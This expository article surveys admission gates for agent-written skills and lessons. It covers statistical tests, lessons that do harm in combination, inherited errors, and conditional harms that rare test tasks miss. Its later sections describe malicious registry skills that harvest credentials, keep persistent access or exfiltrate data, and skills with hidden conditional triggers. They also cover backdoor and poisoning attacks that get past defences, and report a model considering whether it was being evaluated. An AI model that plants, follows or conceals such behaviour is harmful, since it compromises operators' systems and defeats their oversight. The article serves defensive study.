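Chettupalli and Dingari ran the gate with Claude Haiku 5.5 and with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from NVIDIA. In one set of tasks, the model had to find the client with the most errors in a server log. The logs followed two unusual house rules, and a model that didn't know them got the wrong answer in about 95% of variants. One skill explained the rules, while others contained general advice, false rules or answers to old examples. A second set of tasks used sales records with an unexplained code for test orders. Chettupalli and Dingari also tested other people's published skills for writing APA-style references, AP-style news and descriptions of code changes.

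The table lists the main decisions, with the number of variants at which each test ended.

| Skill | Haiku 5.5 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the server logs | Admitted, 28 | Admitted, 29 |
| Code for test orders | Admitted, 52 | Admitted, 50 |
| APA references (published) | Admitted, 72 | Admitted, 64 |
| AP news style (published) | Admitted, 13 | Admitted, 16 |
| Code-change descriptions (published) | Admitted, 11 | Admitted, 12 |
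| General advice on news writing (placebo) | Admitted, 44 | Admitted, 68 |
| General advice on academic writing (placebo) | Futility, 69 | Limit reached, 600 |
| False shortcuts for mathematics | Futility, 29 | Limit reached, 600 |

The helpful skills passed quickly because they improved results by a large margin. On the server logs, Haiku passed all 28 variants with the skill and none without it. In the more realistic case of the APA skill, Haiku passed 71 of 72 variants with the skill and 61 without it.

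The news-writing placebo raised both models' pass rates, although it was supposed to have no effect. Haiku passed 9 of 44 variants with it and 1 without it, and Nemotron passed 8 of 68 with it and none without it. The placebo contained none of the rules that the verifier checked, only general advice on reporting, checking facts and making corrections. Chettupalli and Dingari think this advice reminded the models of newspaper conventions they already knew. Haiku used AP form for sums of money in 10 of the 26 articles that needed it when given the placebo, and in none without it. The gate was right to admit the text, because it raised the pass rate. The case also shows how hard it is to write a placebo for a language model. A text about an unrelated activity would have been safer.

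Chettupalli and Dingari wrote the mathematics skill to do harm, with false shortcuts for recognising primes and dividing large numbers. It lowered Haiku's pass rate by 31 points but raised Nemotron's by 5.7 points, because the shortcuts made Nemotron finish more often. Without the skill, Nemotron reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering in 35% of its responses, compared with 1% with the skill.

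The gate did not admit the skill for Nemotron because 600 variants were too few to confirm a lift of that size. Resampling the results suggested that the median test would need 1,205 variants, even if the true lift were 5.7 points. The threshold was well above 20 because this was the second test in its registry. An operator who did admit the skill would have good evidence that it helps Nemotron, but would still be giving its agents false mathematics.

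On tasks from a generator that Google DeepMind built, three published mathematics skills lowered the observed pass rate on both models, and the gate refused all three. On the other generated tasks, which Chettupalli and Dingari built themselves, every published skill passed. The researchers have therefore yet to show the gate admitting a skill on tasks that someone else designed. These results also don't show how often published skills help in general, because the researchers looked specifically for skills with rules a program could check.

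A test on the full benchmark of Li and colleagues was less successful. Failures in the software that ran the agents left only 29 of the 87 tasks usable. The test treated all the curated skills as one library, finished with a wealth of 2.25, and admitted nothing. It cost about $75, far more than any of the trials on generated tasks.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate from this gate is evidence that a skill has a positive average lift for one agent (one model in one harness) on one family of generated tasks. It applies to the model as its provider served it during the test. The lift is measured against a baseline the examiner chose, which may be no skill or an earlier version of the same skill.

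Admission gives little information about the size of a skill's lift. Because the gate stops testing when the results look good, the measured lift is usually too high. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, admitted skills with a true lift of 5 points had a measured lift about 67% higher than that. The certificate's lower limit is valid but barely above zero. An operator who needs to know the size can continue the test after admission.

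A refusal is not evidence of harm either. In the trial with sales records, Haiku failed every time a skill with a false pricing rule changed its result. The gate stopped that test after 26 variants, when the data were still compatible with a lift of up to 16.6 points. To label a skill harmful, the operator would need a separate test with its own error allowance.

A certificate also doesn't mean that a skill is safe. Chettupalli and Dingari ran a security scanner over the skills in Li and colleagues' benchmark and found no relation between the risk score and the measured lift. One skill contained instructions to guess passwords, collect private keys and give the agent permanent access to a server, though its task required none of these.

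The betting test also measures only the average, so a lesson that wins on 12.5% of variants and loses on 7.5% will pass if the test runs long enough. Wang and colleagues' gate can count each loss more heavily than a win, and it rejects any edit that breaks more than a set share of the tasks agents already solve. On one benchmark, edits that passed the usual test, which requires a higher average score, broke 42.8% of the tasks the model had been solving. Edits that passed the stricter gate broke none, and final scores were higher in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The guarantee covers one comparison at a time, not a long series of decisions on the same tasks.

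If every generated variant contains a stale lock, the test will record no losses for the lock-file lesson. At a lift of 30 points, the lesson would reach the required 14 wins in about 47 variants, or 94 runs, for less than $19. More variants of the same kind would make the operator more confident without testing the lesson on tasks where the lock isn't stale.

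## Lessons that pass alone but do harm together

Suppose two agents submit lessons on the same day. One is the lock-file lesson, and the other is "to import records faster, divide them among several workers". The operator tests each lesson alone on the ten database tasks, then tests both together. The following results are invented.

| Lessons available | Attempts passed | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
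| Neither | 20 of 30 | – |
| Lock-file lesson | 29 of 30 | +30 points |
| Parallel-import lesson | 20 of 30 | 0 |
| Both | 12 of 30 | −27 points |

With only the parallel-import lesson, the workers wait for one another's locks, so the lesson does no harm. With both lessons, each worker deletes the others' locks, so several write at once and corrupt the database. The crashed program left only stale locks, but the workers' own locks are live. A gate that tests each lesson separately and rejects only harmful ones would admit both.

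### Measuring combined harm

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, define both kinds of harm as differences in pass rate. If *R*(*M*) is the agents' pass rate on held-out tasks with the pool *M*, the gain from adding a set of lessons *A* is

*g*(*A*) = *R*(*M* ∪ *A*) − *R*(*M*)

A lesson *s* does individual harm if *g*({*s*}) is negative. Two lessons *a* and *b* do combined harm if *g*({*a*}) and *g*({*b*}) are both zero or more but *g*({*a*, *b*}) is negative. In the example, *g*({*a*}) is 0.30, *g*({*b*}) is 0 and *g*({*a*, *b*}) is −0.27.

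A gate that compares each candidate with the current pool can catch this conflict if it tests the lessons in turn. Once the lock-file lesson is in the pool, adding the parallel-import lesson lowers the pass rate from 97% to 40%, so the gate rejects it. But the parallel-import lesson is sound, and the gate rejects it only because it arrived after the lock-file lesson, which is dangerous and stays in the pool. If the operator tests both lessons against the same pool before admitting either, the gate admits both.

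Testing every pair soon becomes expensive. A pool of 179 lessons contains 15,931 pairs, and testing them all at $12 each would cost about $191,000. The operator would still miss conflicts that arise only when three lessons are combined. It makes more sense to test pairs that agents often open together. Security scans that check one skill at a time also miss risky combinations. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found pairs of individually cleared skills that jointly had forbidden capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out. They judged about 18% of the flagged cases to be real risks.

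### Lessons that displace each other

Two lessons can also conflict when an agent reads only one of them. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 312 pairs of public skills in which both skills did the same job. They ran three models in Claude Code with the first skill alone and then with both. Adding the second skill reduced the share of runs that used the first by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for adding an unrelated skill.

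Task completion did not fall, but agents were 5.6 points less likely to carry out behaviour that only the first skill required. In one case, the first skill required the agent to save a handoff note without committing anything to the project's version history. With a similar skill also installed, the agent used that one and committed the work. Both runs completed the task, so a joint test that measured only pass rates would have found no conflict.

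The lock-file lesson and the warning to check whether the other process has stopped can do harm together in this way. An agent that searches for help with a locked database may open either one, and on tasks with stale locks it will pass whichever it opens. To detect the harm, the operator would need a verifier that checks whether the agent followed the warning.

Merging similar lessons would avoid the competition between them. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) describes an existing method, SkillFusion, which labels the conflicts between two skills and compiles both into one. Agents completed more tasks with the merged skill than with the two originals placed one after the other. A merged lesson then has to pass the gate again on the tasks of both originals. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which studied skills trained into a model's parameters, found that repairing a skill for a new combination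 can make it fail its original task.

### Five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2

To see what happens as lessons accumulate, Shang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks scored by programs. They used 50 tasks for learning and 25 for a final test. In each of five rounds, agents attempted every learning task three times, and a model wrote new lessons from the records. The agents' prompts included every lesson in the pool. One version of the system admitted all new lessons, and the other screened them with a gate called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, which had its own 14 tasks. Agents with only three hand-written lessons passed 46% of the learning tasks.

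| Round | Lessons, ungated | Pass rate, ungated | Lessons, gated | Pass rate, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without the gate, the agents lost nearly all they had gained after the first round. With it, they improved in every round and finished 22 points ahead with about a fifth as many lessons.

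Shang and colleagues attribute the decline to harmful lessons, but the size of the pool could also be responsible. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, Zhang (2026) reviews an experiment by Song and Wei in which every skill had helped when tested with its own task. When Song and Wei expanded these small sets into a library of 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 points. They attributed 14 points to agents choosing the wrong skill or none, and 7 (interval −13 to 25) to the longer context. *Skill-Use* (2026) instead found that most of the loss had appeared by ten skills and that little changed up to 30.

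Shang and colleagues' agents had all 179 lessons in their prompts, so they didn't have to find the right file, but the prompts were long. A comparison with 179 lessons that had each passed the gate would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### The two stages of the gate

A new lesson first has to pass three individual checks:

- **Format.** A program checks that the lesson has all the required fields.
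- **Replay.** Agents attempt the 14 gate tasks with the current pool and again with the new lesson added. The pass rate must not fall.
- **Review.** A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing lessons and unsafe advice.

The replay alone is a weak filter. With one attempt per task in each arm, a lesson that lowered the pass rate by 5 points would get through about 46% of the time, under the assumptions of the earlier power calculation.

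The second stage selects lessons that work well together. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate that most raises the joint pass rate on the gate tasks, stopping when no remaining candidate improves it. In the database example, it would add the lock-file lesson and then reject the parallel-import lesson. The joint runs must also include lessons from earlier rounds to catch conflicts with them.

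This is a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. It can miss two lessons that help only as a pair, such as one that recommends a conversion tool and another that explains how to install it.

The replay requires LLM calls, because it runs agents and a language model chooses every command they execute. Shang and colleagues describe the gate as needing little compute because the format check and the replay "require no LLM calls", but that is true only of the format check and the program that scores the replay. The ungated system produced about 36 lessons a round. Replaying that many candidates once on each of the 14 tasks would take about 500 attempts, more than three times the 150 that agents made on the learning tasks.

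The joint stage adds more attempts. Each joint score is the average of three replays, or 42 attempts, and each round has at most 15 candidates. Shang and colleagues count at most 14 joint scores per round, or 588 attempts. A full greedy search that rescored every remaining candidate after each addition could need 105 joint scores, or 4,410 attempts. At 20 cents per attempt, the full search would cost $882, compared with $118 for 14 joint scores. The operator of a large fleet could afford either, but neither amount is negligible compared with the cost of learning the lessons.

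### Removing one check at a time

Shang and colleagues also ran the system without each check. The table gives the results on the learning tasks after round 5.

| Version | Pass rate | Lessons in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review by a model | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay | 62% | 45 |

Two points equal one task in 50, so the format check may have made no difference. Removing the replay caused a 10-point drop, the largest for any check. The replay is the only individual check that tests what agents do with a lesson, so this result supports testing behaviour as well as reading the text.

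Performance fell by 8 points without joint selection, even though each of the 58 lessons had passed all three individual checks. The longer prompt probably doesn't explain this, since ungated agents did nearly as well with 68 lessons and with 105. Conflicts between lessons are a plausible cause. But the joint stage also retests each lesson and requires an improvement, so it would remove some individually harmful lessons that had passed the replay by luck.

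### How far the results can be trusted

The main results come from the same 50 tasks that produced the lessons, so a lesson can raise the score by recording how to solve one of them. Shang and colleagues call these scores an optimistic upper bound. The scores' 95% confidence bands are also about 30 points wide. The researchers rely instead on the shapes of the two curves, arguing that chance could not make one rise and fall while the other rises steadily.

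That argument is too strong. Each round builds on the pool from the round before, so one lucky or unlucky early lesson can affect every later round. Showing how much the curves vary would take several independent five-round runs of each system, not just one. The position of the peak is uncertain too. The pass rates for easy, medium and hard tasks imply an ungated total of 62% in round 2 and 60% in round 3, the reverse of the published totals. The final 22-point gap is harder to dismiss, because it is a net difference of 11 tasks out of 50.

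The gate also reused its 14 tasks in every round, which gives lessons repeated chances to pass by suiting those tasks in particular.

The 25 final tasks avoid both problems because neither the learning nor the gate had used them. Shang and colleagues froze the gated pool of 37 lessons and gave it to five models. All five scored 8 to 16 points higher than with the three hand-written lessons. Hy3, which had produced the lessons, rose from 32% to 44%, a gain of 12 points compared with 26 on the learning tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained the most, rising from 36% to 52%.

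Each model's gain amounts to two to four of the 25 tasks. The agreement between models makes it less likely that the gains came from luck in individual attempts, but all five models attempted the same tasks with the same lessons. Lessons don't always seem to transfer so well. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found that on about 37% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others.

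The final test also had no ungated pool for comparison, so the lessons were useful, but we can't tell whether the gate made them so. The only comparison of gated and ungated pools outside the learning tasks used 200 short exercises in translating instructions into shell commands. Agents passed 57.5% with the hand-written lessons, 65.5% with the ungated pool and 69.0% with the gated one. The gated pool's lead over the ungated one was seven exercises, which could easily be chance. The ungated pool contained all 179 untested lessons, and agents using it still scored 8 points higher than with the hand-written ones.

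### Errors passed on to later lessons

A bad lesson also affects the lessons that agents write after reading it. Suppose agents use the lock-file lesson for a month and their tasks succeed. One of them then writes, "before any import, clear leftover lock files". This version is broader and more dangerous, and it will stay in the pool if the operator deletes only the original.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for a mistake that passes from one lesson to another. A lesson influences what an agent does, the record of the run preserves those actions, and a model later draws a new lesson from the record. The model can repeat the original lesson's mistake without seeing that lesson. They labelled a lesson suspect when agents that retrieved it did worse than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with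 a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves. However, a lesson could also be labelled suspect because it belongs to harder tasks.

More controlled experiments show how far an error can spread. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), agents kept a running account and repeatedly compressed it into a new memory. One planted error made about seven of the next eight steps wrong, compared with none when no error was planted. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes a store that became 99% false without any attacker, because the agent kept writing new records based on false ones it had read.

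Errors that a new lesson inherits from an older one are also hard for a gate to detect. If the older lesson is already in the pool, agents in both arms of a paired trial follow it, so the new lesson has a lift of about zero. A gate that requires only "no worse" will probably admit it. The operator can uncover the error by repeating the trial without the lessons that the new one came from.

### Deleting bad lessons afterwards

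After the ungated pass rate fell from 62% to 50%, Shang and colleagues tried to repair the pool of lessons. Deleting eight harmful lessons from which others had developed recovered about 2 of the 12 points lost, and deleting their descendants as well recovered about 7. One of the deleted lessons, on resolving conflicts in the version-control system Git, had led to two others on related procedures. With those two still in the pool, agents failed four of the seven Git tasks in the final test.

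The experiment does not fully support Shang and colleagues' conclusion that the damage is irreversible and that testing before admission is necessary. A recovery of 2 points is only one task, and the 12-point loss is probably an overestimate because they measured it from the best of five rounds. Descendants of the eight lessons also cannot explain the 5.6-point loss that remained after those descendants were gone. Other harmful lessons or the size of the pool may explain it.

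Looking for a few bad lessons to delete may also be a mistake, because deleting a lesson that helps on some tasks and hurts on others removes its benefits too. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) measured 103 skills on 15 tasks and found that over 90% were mixed in this way, although some of the measured differences were noise.

An operator that keeps old versions of the pool could also repair it by restoring the 105 lessons of round 3. But the fleet would lose any useful lessons it had learned since, and it would already have done a lot of work with bad ones. Both problems are good practical reasons to test lessons before admitting them, even if the pool can be repaired later.

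The operator can make repair easier by recording which lessons an agent had read when it wrote a new one. This works best when agents open lessons individually. Shang and colleagues count a lesson as a descendant of another if it was written with the other in context. With the whole pool in every prompt, every lesson from round 1 is therefore an ancestor of every lesson from rounds 2 to 5.

Testing lessons before admitting them keeps later lessons from inheriting an error only if the test detects the original error. If the test misses the danger in the lock-file lesson, it will probably miss it in the broader lesson too.

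## Why held-out tasks miss harm that appears only under certain conditions

A gate can detect a conditional harm only if the condition arises in at least one of its trials. Suppose a lesson does harm on a fraction *q* of the fleet's tasks, and the operator draws *n* independent test tasks at random from the same work. Each task misses the harm with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that at least one includes it is

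1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the harm occurs on one task in 10,000, 200 tests have about a 2% chance of including it, and it takes about 30,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%. A fleet that handles a million tasks a day encounters the same harm about 100 times a day. On average, the first occurrence comes about 14 minutes after the operator releases the lesson.

| Harm occurs on | Chance that 10 tests include it | Chance that 200 tests include it | Tests for a 95% chance | Times a day in the fleet |
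|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 87% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 18% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 299,572 | 10 |

For a rare harm, the number of tests in the fourth column is about 3/*q*. By the same rule, if 200 random tests turn up no harm, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%, which would still allow 15,000 harmful outcomes a day.

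Running 30,000 paired trials at 20 cents a run would cost $12,000 per lesson. At a thousand lessons a day, the trials would cost $12 million a day, 60 times what the fleet spends on its ordinary work.

Rare harms also add up across a pool of lessons. If 1,000 lessons each harm 1 in 10,000 tasks, independently and at random, about 9.5% of tasks are harmed by at least one lesson.

### The effect on the measured lift

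Even when the tests do include the harm, the average barely changes. If a lesson raises the pass rate by *L* points on ordinary tasks and lowers it by *H* points where the condition holds, its lift is

(1 − *q*) × *L* − *q* × *H*

A lesson might add 5 points on ordinary tasks but turn certain success into certain failure on one task in 10,000. Its lift would be 0.9999 × 5 − 0.0001 × 100, or about 4.99 points. Even if the operator knew that the lift would be exactly 5 points without the harm, telling 4.99 from 5 would take about 110 million paired tasks, under the assumptions of the earlier power calculation.

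### How the lock-file lesson gets through

Suppose the fleet runs a million tasks a day, 10,000 of them involve a locked database, and in 100 of those another process is still writing. The lock-file lesson does harm in one task in 10,000 overall, but in one in 100 of the tasks where agents would use it. The lesson could pass the gate in three ways.

One reason is that the tests never include a live lock. In all ten database tasks, a crashed program left the lock behind, so *q* is zero in the tests, whatever its value in the fleet's real work. Ten locked databases drawn at random from that work would have a 10% chance of including a live lock, and 299 would have a 95% chance.

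Harm may depend on the agent's configuration instead of the task. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a program that searches for agent configurations under which a skill leads to malicious actions. It found at least one for 75.1% of 473 public skills. The figure doesn't show how often these skills do harm, because the program looked for bad configurations and used simulated tools. But a gate that tests every lesson in one configuration would miss harm that depends on another.

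Alternatively, a test may include a live lock, but the verifier checks only for the new records, not for the other process's lost data. An agent with the lesson then passes, while an agent without it may wait until it runs out of time and fail. The gate would count the harmful run as a win for the lesson, and more live locks in the tests would further raise the lesson's measured benefit.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky third-party skills, includes several harms of this kind. One class of skill appears to help with scheduling or setting up the agent's environment, but leaves recurring tasks or background services running after the job ends. Another sends local data to an outside service, disguised as logging or diagnostics. In both cases, the agent can still do the requested work well. A lesson written in good faith can have similar side effects. Advice to start a helper program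 in the background might help agents solve every test task, but leave thousands of these programs running across the fleet.

The lesson can also pass when the verifier records the damage correctly, if the gate uses only the average success rate. On the 9,900 stale locks a day, the lesson raises the success rate by 30 points, which adds 2,970 successful imports. On the 100 live locks, agents that would have waited and succeeded now corrupt the database. The net gain is 2,870 imports, or 28.7 points, so the gate admits the lesson. This calculation counts each corrupted database as one failed import. If a corrupted database is more than about 30 times as bad as a failed import, the lesson does more harm than good.

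### Honest lessons and planted ones

The formula at the start of this section works for honest lessons that their authors stated too broadly. The agent that wrote the lock-file lesson left out live locks because it didn't know about them, not because the tests lacked them. If the operator samples tasks at random, the odds in the table apply.

Hand-built tasks may catch the harm less often than those odds suggest. A person writing a test about locked databases will probably think first of a crashed program, which is also the case that most lessons on the subject come from. The lesson and its test can then accidentally omit the same condition.

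An attacker can deliberately choose a condition that the trusted tasks are unlikely to contain. A condition that holds on a tenth of the fleet's work would almost certainly appear in 200 tasks drawn at random from that work, but when the attacker chooses the condition this way, its frequency in real work doesn't predict the chance of catching the harm. Zeno's late draw and Chettupalli and Dingari's hidden variants give limited protection. They conceal which tasks will be used to judge a lesson, but the attacker only needs to know what kind of tasks they are.

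Researchers have demonstrated skills with hidden conditional behaviour, and *AgentCanary* (2026) includes such skills in a security test for agents. An agent may also behave differently in a gate than at work because of the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

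### RONI against targeted poisoning

Machine learning researchers met this problem long before agents had skills. RONI, the with-and-without test for training examples, measures a spam filter's performance on ordinary mail. It caught every dictionary attack because those attacks damaged that performance.

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested RONI against their own attack, StingRay, which has a much narrower aim. StingRay makes a classifier misclassify one chosen case, such as a particular malicious Android app, with little effect on its other answers. It uses training examples that have correct labels, look ordinary and each do little damage alone.

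They also built a target-aware version of RONI, which measures each training example's effect on the attacked case alone. The table gives the results for three systems. Performance is relative to the same system before the attack, and a value of 1 means no loss.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Performance after attack | Attacks fixed by RONI | Attacks fixed by target-aware RONI | Performance after target-aware RONI |
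|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detector | 50% | 0.99 | 0% | 15% | 0.98 |
| Predictor of software exploits | 6% | 1.00 | 0% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Predictor of data breaches | 34% | 0.98 | Timed out | 20% | 0.96 |

The malware detector lost only 1% of its performance, although half the attacks succeeded. A defence based on overall performance therefore has almost nothing to detect. Similarly, when a gate tests lessons on trusted tasks, an improvement of 4.99 points can hardly be distinguished from one of 5.

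The experiment tested RONI under harder conditions than a trusted set would provide, because Suciu and colleagues assumed that the defender had no clean test data. They used a variant of RONI that lowers its threshold step by step. RONI also often timed out, so the malware result covers only 97 successful attacks. Clean data would probably have made little difference unless it included the attacked case or something very similar, since the attack hardly affected anything else.

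Suciu and colleagues consider RONI "generally effective against indiscriminate attacks", but both versions of RONI missed most of StingRay's low-impact poisoned examples. Lowering the threshold caught more of them but also rejected more benign examples, and an attacker could respond by making each poisoned example weaker.

The target-aware version did better because it checked the case the attacker chose. But the defender has to know which case that is, and usually learns this only after the classifier has got it wrong. On the exploit predictor, this version also reduced the system's performance by a third.

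Target-aware RONI still missed most attacks because StingRay spreads its effect over many examples, 77 on average for the malware detector, so no single example changes the answer much. A harmful lesson can often do its damage alone, so a test that includes the right condition should work considerably better for lessons than target-aware RONI did for training data. One run with a live lock, scored by a verifier that checks both processes' records, could be enough to expose the lock-file lesson.

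### Backdoors in rare inputs

Federated learning has the same weakness, as Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attack of the Tails*. They made models give wrong answers on natural but rare inputs, which they called edge cases, whereas many earlier backdoors used an artificial trigger. They defined an edge-case set as one in which every example has a probability of at most *p* under the usual data distribution, for some small *p* above zero. They excluded inputs with zero probability because those are easier to recognise as unusual.

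For CIFAR-10, which contains no Southwest Airlines planes, they taught the model to label pictures of those planes as trucks. For handwritten digits, they taught it to read sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. A server could have a clean trusted set from either original dataset and see no sign of the backdoor.

The attacks worked when as few as 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. Carefully tuned versions got past every defence Wang and colleagues tried, including Krum, limits on the size of each update and a median-based method. Krum strengthened some attacks because it selects a single client's model and sometimes chose the attacker's. Wang and colleagues didn't test any defence that uses trusted data, such as FLTrust, which weakens backdoors by limiting each client's influence.

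When honest clients held half of the rare edge cases, with correct labels, the attack became less effective but remained fairly strong.

Filtering out unusual clients can also exclude honest ones. In one experiment, an honest client had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline missing from CIFAR-10. Krum kept out the attacker but rejected this client too, and the final model did poorly on WOW planes. A gate that treated every lesson about unfamiliar conditions as suspicious would lose lessons from agents that do unusual work, including warnings about rare dangers.

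Wang and colleagues also gave theoretical reasons why backdoors are hard to find. They proved that checking whether a common type of neural network matches a given function on every possible input is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all cases efficiently. The proof covers only the worst case, so some backdoors may still be easy to find.

Their second result concerns a backdoor that affects only a tiny region of the possible inputs. In a simple version, a network with *n* inputs between 0 and 1 gives a wrong answer only when the average input exceeds a threshold. Their proof sketch mistakenly sets the threshold at one half, which the average of random inputs exceeds half the time. A threshold of three quarters works. The average of uniformly random inputs exceeds it with probability at most e^(−*n*/8), which is less than one in 70 billion for 200 inputs. Random testing would never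 find this backdoor in practice, but anyone who knew the rule could trigger it.

Harm from edge cases can fall mostly on a few people. Wang and colleagues give the examples of uncommon handwriting styles and images of particular ethnic groups. Across a fleet, harmful outcomes could average one in 10,000 tasks but be much more frequent for one customer. For example, a company with several programs writing to the same database would encounter live locks far more often than most.

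### Malicious skills in public registries

The best field evidence on planted skills comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills from two community registries and searched the instructions and code for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds, invoking it three to five times on varied inputs. The sandbox recorded network traffic and contained fake credentials as bait. They manually reviewed the 762 candidates that set off a warning and confirmed that 157 were malicious. The registries removed all 157.

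Of the 157 skills, 115 did something that a reader could not have inferred from the public description. Conditional triggers made up 18.4% of these undocumented behaviours. More than half of the malicious skills came from a single actor, so the percentages partly reflect that actor's habits.

Liu and colleagues also examined by hand a sample of 413 candidates that the sandbox had not confirmed. In 93.2%, they found dormant triggers that had not activated during the 60 seconds, though they did not establish that all of these were malicious. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9%, or about eight skills, were real attacks that needed more than one session to run. If the sample is typical, the sandbox missed about 80 such attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates, about half as many as it confirmed. The true number could be higher, because some of the dormant triggers may have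 been malicious and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

A gate would have some advantages over this sandbox, because the gate's tasks usually last longer than a minute and resemble real work. But Liu and colleagues were looking for malice and used tools that could detect stolen credentials and unexpected connections. A gate that checks only whether agents finish the task would miss some attacks that their sandbox caught.

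Their numbers don't measure how common planted lessons are in private pools. Anyone could publish a skill in these registries, whereas most lessons in a fleet come from the operator's own agents. An attacker would have to influence one of those agents first, for example through a document it reads.

### Sound experience applied too widely

Harm can also come from lessons based entirely on true records. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied how agents turn past experience into memory and use that memory to make decisions. In one type of test, scope poisoning, every record is authentic, but the history gives a misleading picture of where an approach applies. The agent forms a policy from this history and then faces new situations, some within the original scope and some outside it.

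The researchers measured how often agents kept to the correct behaviour:

| Model | Within the original scope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 52.0% |

An operator whose trusted tasks all fell within the original scope would see almost perfect behaviour. Random sampling would help only slightly if situations outside that scope were rare. If they made up 1% of the work, DeepSeek's overall rate would still be 98.7%.

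The problem extended beyond these two models. Across six models, scope poisoning led to the wrong behaviour on 46.9% to 71.3% of multiple-choice questions and 51.7% to 75.3% of open-ended ones. These rates include only questions that the model answered correctly both without any memory and with a memory formed from a sound history. The researchers also designed each artificial scenario around a conflict between two behaviours. The results therefore show how badly an overbroad lesson can mislead an agent, but they do not measure how often agents write such lessons.

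A related experiment suggests how such lessons arise. When Pan and colleagues had agents form their memory from a deliberately chosen subset of a pool of experiences, DeepSeek kept to the correct behaviour on only 28.8% of questions and Claude on 47.6%. With the whole pool, the rates were 96.2% and 93.7%. Some of the improvement may have come from having more evidence, not just more balanced evidence. Still, an agent that has seen only one stale lock is in a similar position to the agents given the subset. If it had also seen a live lock, it might have included the missing condition in its lesson.

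Existing defences did little to stop scope poisoning. On DeepSeek's multiple-choice questions, the attack succeeded 70.4% of the time with no defence, 69.5% with a language model as judge and 63.8% with the best of the five defences tested. A keyword filter made no difference. These defences have little to detect when all the records supporting a memory are true. The lock-file lesson would be hard to catch for the same reason, since deleting the lock did work.

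## Checks that make conditional harm easier to find

A gate that draws tasks at random will include a task with a live lock only by chance. An operator who suspects that live locks matter can deliberately build such a task, and the lesson's text offers clues about what to suspect.

### Tests built from the lesson's text

The operator or a language model splits the lesson into conditions and actions. "If the database is locked, delete the lock file and retry" has one condition and two actions. For each condition, the operator builds a task where the condition holds, a task where it doesn't, and at least one misleading task, where it holds or seems to hold but the action is wrong.

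The misleading tasks need the most thought. A tester who tried only "locked" and "not locked" could still miss the harm, because the database really is locked when another process is writing. To find such cases, the tester can ask what else could cause the same symptom and who might still need whatever the action removes.

The following results are invented, with three attempts per task in each arm.

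| Task | Is the database locked? | Passed without the lesson | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crashed program left a lock behind | Yes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The disk is full | No | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Another process is still writing | Yes, but the lock is live | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The user's account is locked, and a file called "packages.lock" lists software versions | It only seems so | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

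These 24 runs cost $4.80 at 20 cents each, not counting the work of building the tasks and checking their verifiers. Three attempts are enough here because the lesson does damage in every run with a live lock. If it did damage in only half of them, three attempts would miss the harm one time in eight.

The operator should keep these results separate from the lesson's lift. Passes on the four tasks fall from 11 of 12 to 8 of 12, but that drop doesn't estimate the average effect on a fleet where stale locks outnumber live ones by 99 to 1.

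This way of building tasks is a proposal, but Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower version in *No Attack Required* that derives tests only from the safety rules written in a skill. In their system, SEFZ, a language model helps turn each rule into a pattern that must not occur in the record of a run, such as a deletion that follows a user's request with no confirmation in between. The model then writes ordinary requests that might produce this pattern and keeps varying the most promising ones. For example, the user might ask the agent to "take care of" a file rather than "delete" it, or mention that a spouse has already agreed. An agent runs each request three times in a sandbox, and a program searches the combined record for the pattern.

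Of the 402 skills tested, 120 had at least one rule that agents broke. One smart-home skill required confirmation before unlocking a door, but an agent told "Unlock the front door" did so immediately. The confirmation step relied on keyboard input that the agent couldn't give, and another command reached the lock without confirmation.

Testing took an average of 11 minutes per skill. On a sample of 50 skills, SEFZ found violations in 17, compared with 8 when it varied requests using fixed templates. The 30% share doesn't apply to skills in general, because the researchers selected these 402 from 13,433 for having explicit safety rules and handling sensitive resources. Merging three runs into one record could also produce a path that no single run followed.

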